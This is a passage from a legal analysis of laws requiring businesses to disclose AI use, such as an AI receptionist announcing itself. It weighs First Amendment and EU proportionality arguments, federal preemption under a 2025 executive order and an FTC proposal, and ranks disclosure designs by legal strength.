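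One objection is that enforcement could expose anonymous human speakers. Suppose an anonymous account keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who reports it as an undisclosed bot. A prosecutor can investigate only by finding whoever runs it. If a person runs it, they may have to give up their anonymity to prove it. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing since 1960, with narrow exceptions. Lamo and Calo noted that people could still prove they were human through conversation because chatbots were limited, but predicted that the problem would worsen as bots improved. Recent Turing test results suggest that a text conversation can no longer easily prove that someone is human.

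They also argue that a universal duty to disclose would be both too broad and too narrow. It would spoil artworks that depend on doubt about whether the author is a machine, but it wouldn't stop a thousand labeled bots from pushing a slogan up a platform's list of trending topics. Labeling every bot would also let platforms or foreign governments block them all at once.

These objections are weak in the clinic's case. Its callers know which business they have called, and if someone mistakes a receptionist for an AI, the receptionist is still speaking for that business, not as an anonymous critic. The clinic could satisfy an inspector with its call records. Lamo and Calo themselves suggest that legislators start with commercial bots, because disclosure is unlikely to detract from a commercial message.

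*Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, praises California's 2018 bot law as a possible template because it is so narrow. But the law is narrow because it requires an intent to mislead, which leaves most undisclosed bots outside it. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, suggests expanding the law's commercial part and avoiding the appearance of targeting politics. The election part of New Jersey's law would be most at risk, since it requires disclosure even without any intent to mislead.

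Courts have treated label requirements for political speech strictly. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an AI imitation of her voice. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on parodies. The required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October. In a passage quoted by the free-speech group FIRE, he wrote that fear of manipulated media gave legislators no "unbridled license to bulldoze over" the tradition of critique, parody and satire. He struck the law down in August 2025 and held that federal law on platform liability barred a companion law on deepfakes.

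The next dispute may be over journalism. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which requires labels on news content substantially created with generative AI. *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (Calvert, 2026) raises the First Amendment problems with such a mandate. Newspaper articles aren't commercial speech merely because readers pay for them.

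Rules about how platforms handle other people's speech fall in between, and judges disagree about them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they treat categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld the state's law on disclosing content-moderation policies (Law360, *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*). A notice that an AI has answered the phone is easier to defend than either law, because the clinic doesn't have to define hate speech or take a position on anything.

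### Does federal policy override state disclosure laws?

Federal law can override, or *preempt*, state law, but no federal measure so far clearly preempts state laws requiring AI notices. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considers onerous. The list must include laws that compel disclosures in ways that would violate the Constitution. State notice laws could therefore be targeted, but a court would still have to find a violation.

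The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized headlines that reported otherwise. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later Congress had stalled and states were passing narrower laws, many on situations where people may not know they are dealing with AI. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026.

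The order also led to the FTC's July 2026 proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) quote its key sentence on preemption, under which a state law "that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with the FTC Act. They object that the FTC named no such law, and that a policy statement cannot preempt anything because it lacks the force of law. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's concerns about state regulation but also doubts that the FTC Act is the right tool. It reads the proposal as aimed particularly at Colorado's law on automated decisions. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both that law and the FTC Act.

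A truthful AI notice doesn't deceive consumers, so the proposal's own theory doesn't apply to it. The clinic can comply with both a state notice law and the FTC Act with the same sentence. The two would conflict only in an odd case, such as a state law that required an AI notice while a human was speaking. A new federal statute could change this, depending on whether Congress preempted all state AI rules or left consumer protection to the states.

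### Proportionality in the European Union

EU law doesn't limit compelled disclosure to cases of deception. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence and is proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court considers whether the measure is suitable for a legitimate aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Consumer protection is a legitimate aim in its own right.

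The Court of Justice gives EU legislators considerable room to regulate what businesses say. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), it accepted that freedom of expression covers the labels on mineral water but upheld limits on what a seller could claim about sodium. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), it upheld health warnings covering 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs. Smoking is far more dangerous than mistaking an AI receptionist for a person, but a one-sentence spoken disclosure also burdens a business far less than those warnings do.

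A business could cite the AI Act's obviousness exception as proof that a less restrictive rule is available. But a rule with that exception may not protect people as well as one without it, because it depends on providers assessing their own systems correctly.

The AI Act harmonizes the rules for AI systems across the EU, which may also limit what an individual member state can require. Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties in national law for deployers, but doesn't mention providers. A country that wanted an unconditional notice would therefore face less legal risk if it placed the duty on the clinic, as deployer, rather than on the vendor, as provider.

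### The legally safest designs

The table ranks unconditional designs by how well they would probably fare under the First Amendment.

| Design | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful answer when a customer asks | Very strong | A false answer would be deceptive anyway |
| One opening sentence from a business's AI | Strong | It is factual, brief and about the business's own service |
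| Reminders at fixed intervals | Less certain | Repetition adds to the burden, and the benefit to users who already know is unproven |
| A notice from every bot, whatever its purpose | Weak | It reaches political, artistic and anonymous speakers |
| A warning that AI is harmful or manipulative | Weak | It makes the business voice a contested opinion |

Among designs that reach people who suspect nothing, a one-sentence disclosure at the start of the conversation is the legally safest. To help it survive a challenge, a legislature could limit the duty to commercial services, place it on the business and require a correction when a human takes over. It could also exempt products such as labeled AI apps and talking ovens, which would remove many of the cases where a challenger could argue that everyone already knows they are talking to an AI.

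The legislature should also put its evidence on record, because California lost part of *NIFLA* by failing to show that anyone lacked the information. The voice-clone experiments would help, but a survey of people who had just called businesses that use AI assistants would help more, because it would measure the mistake the notice is meant to prevent.
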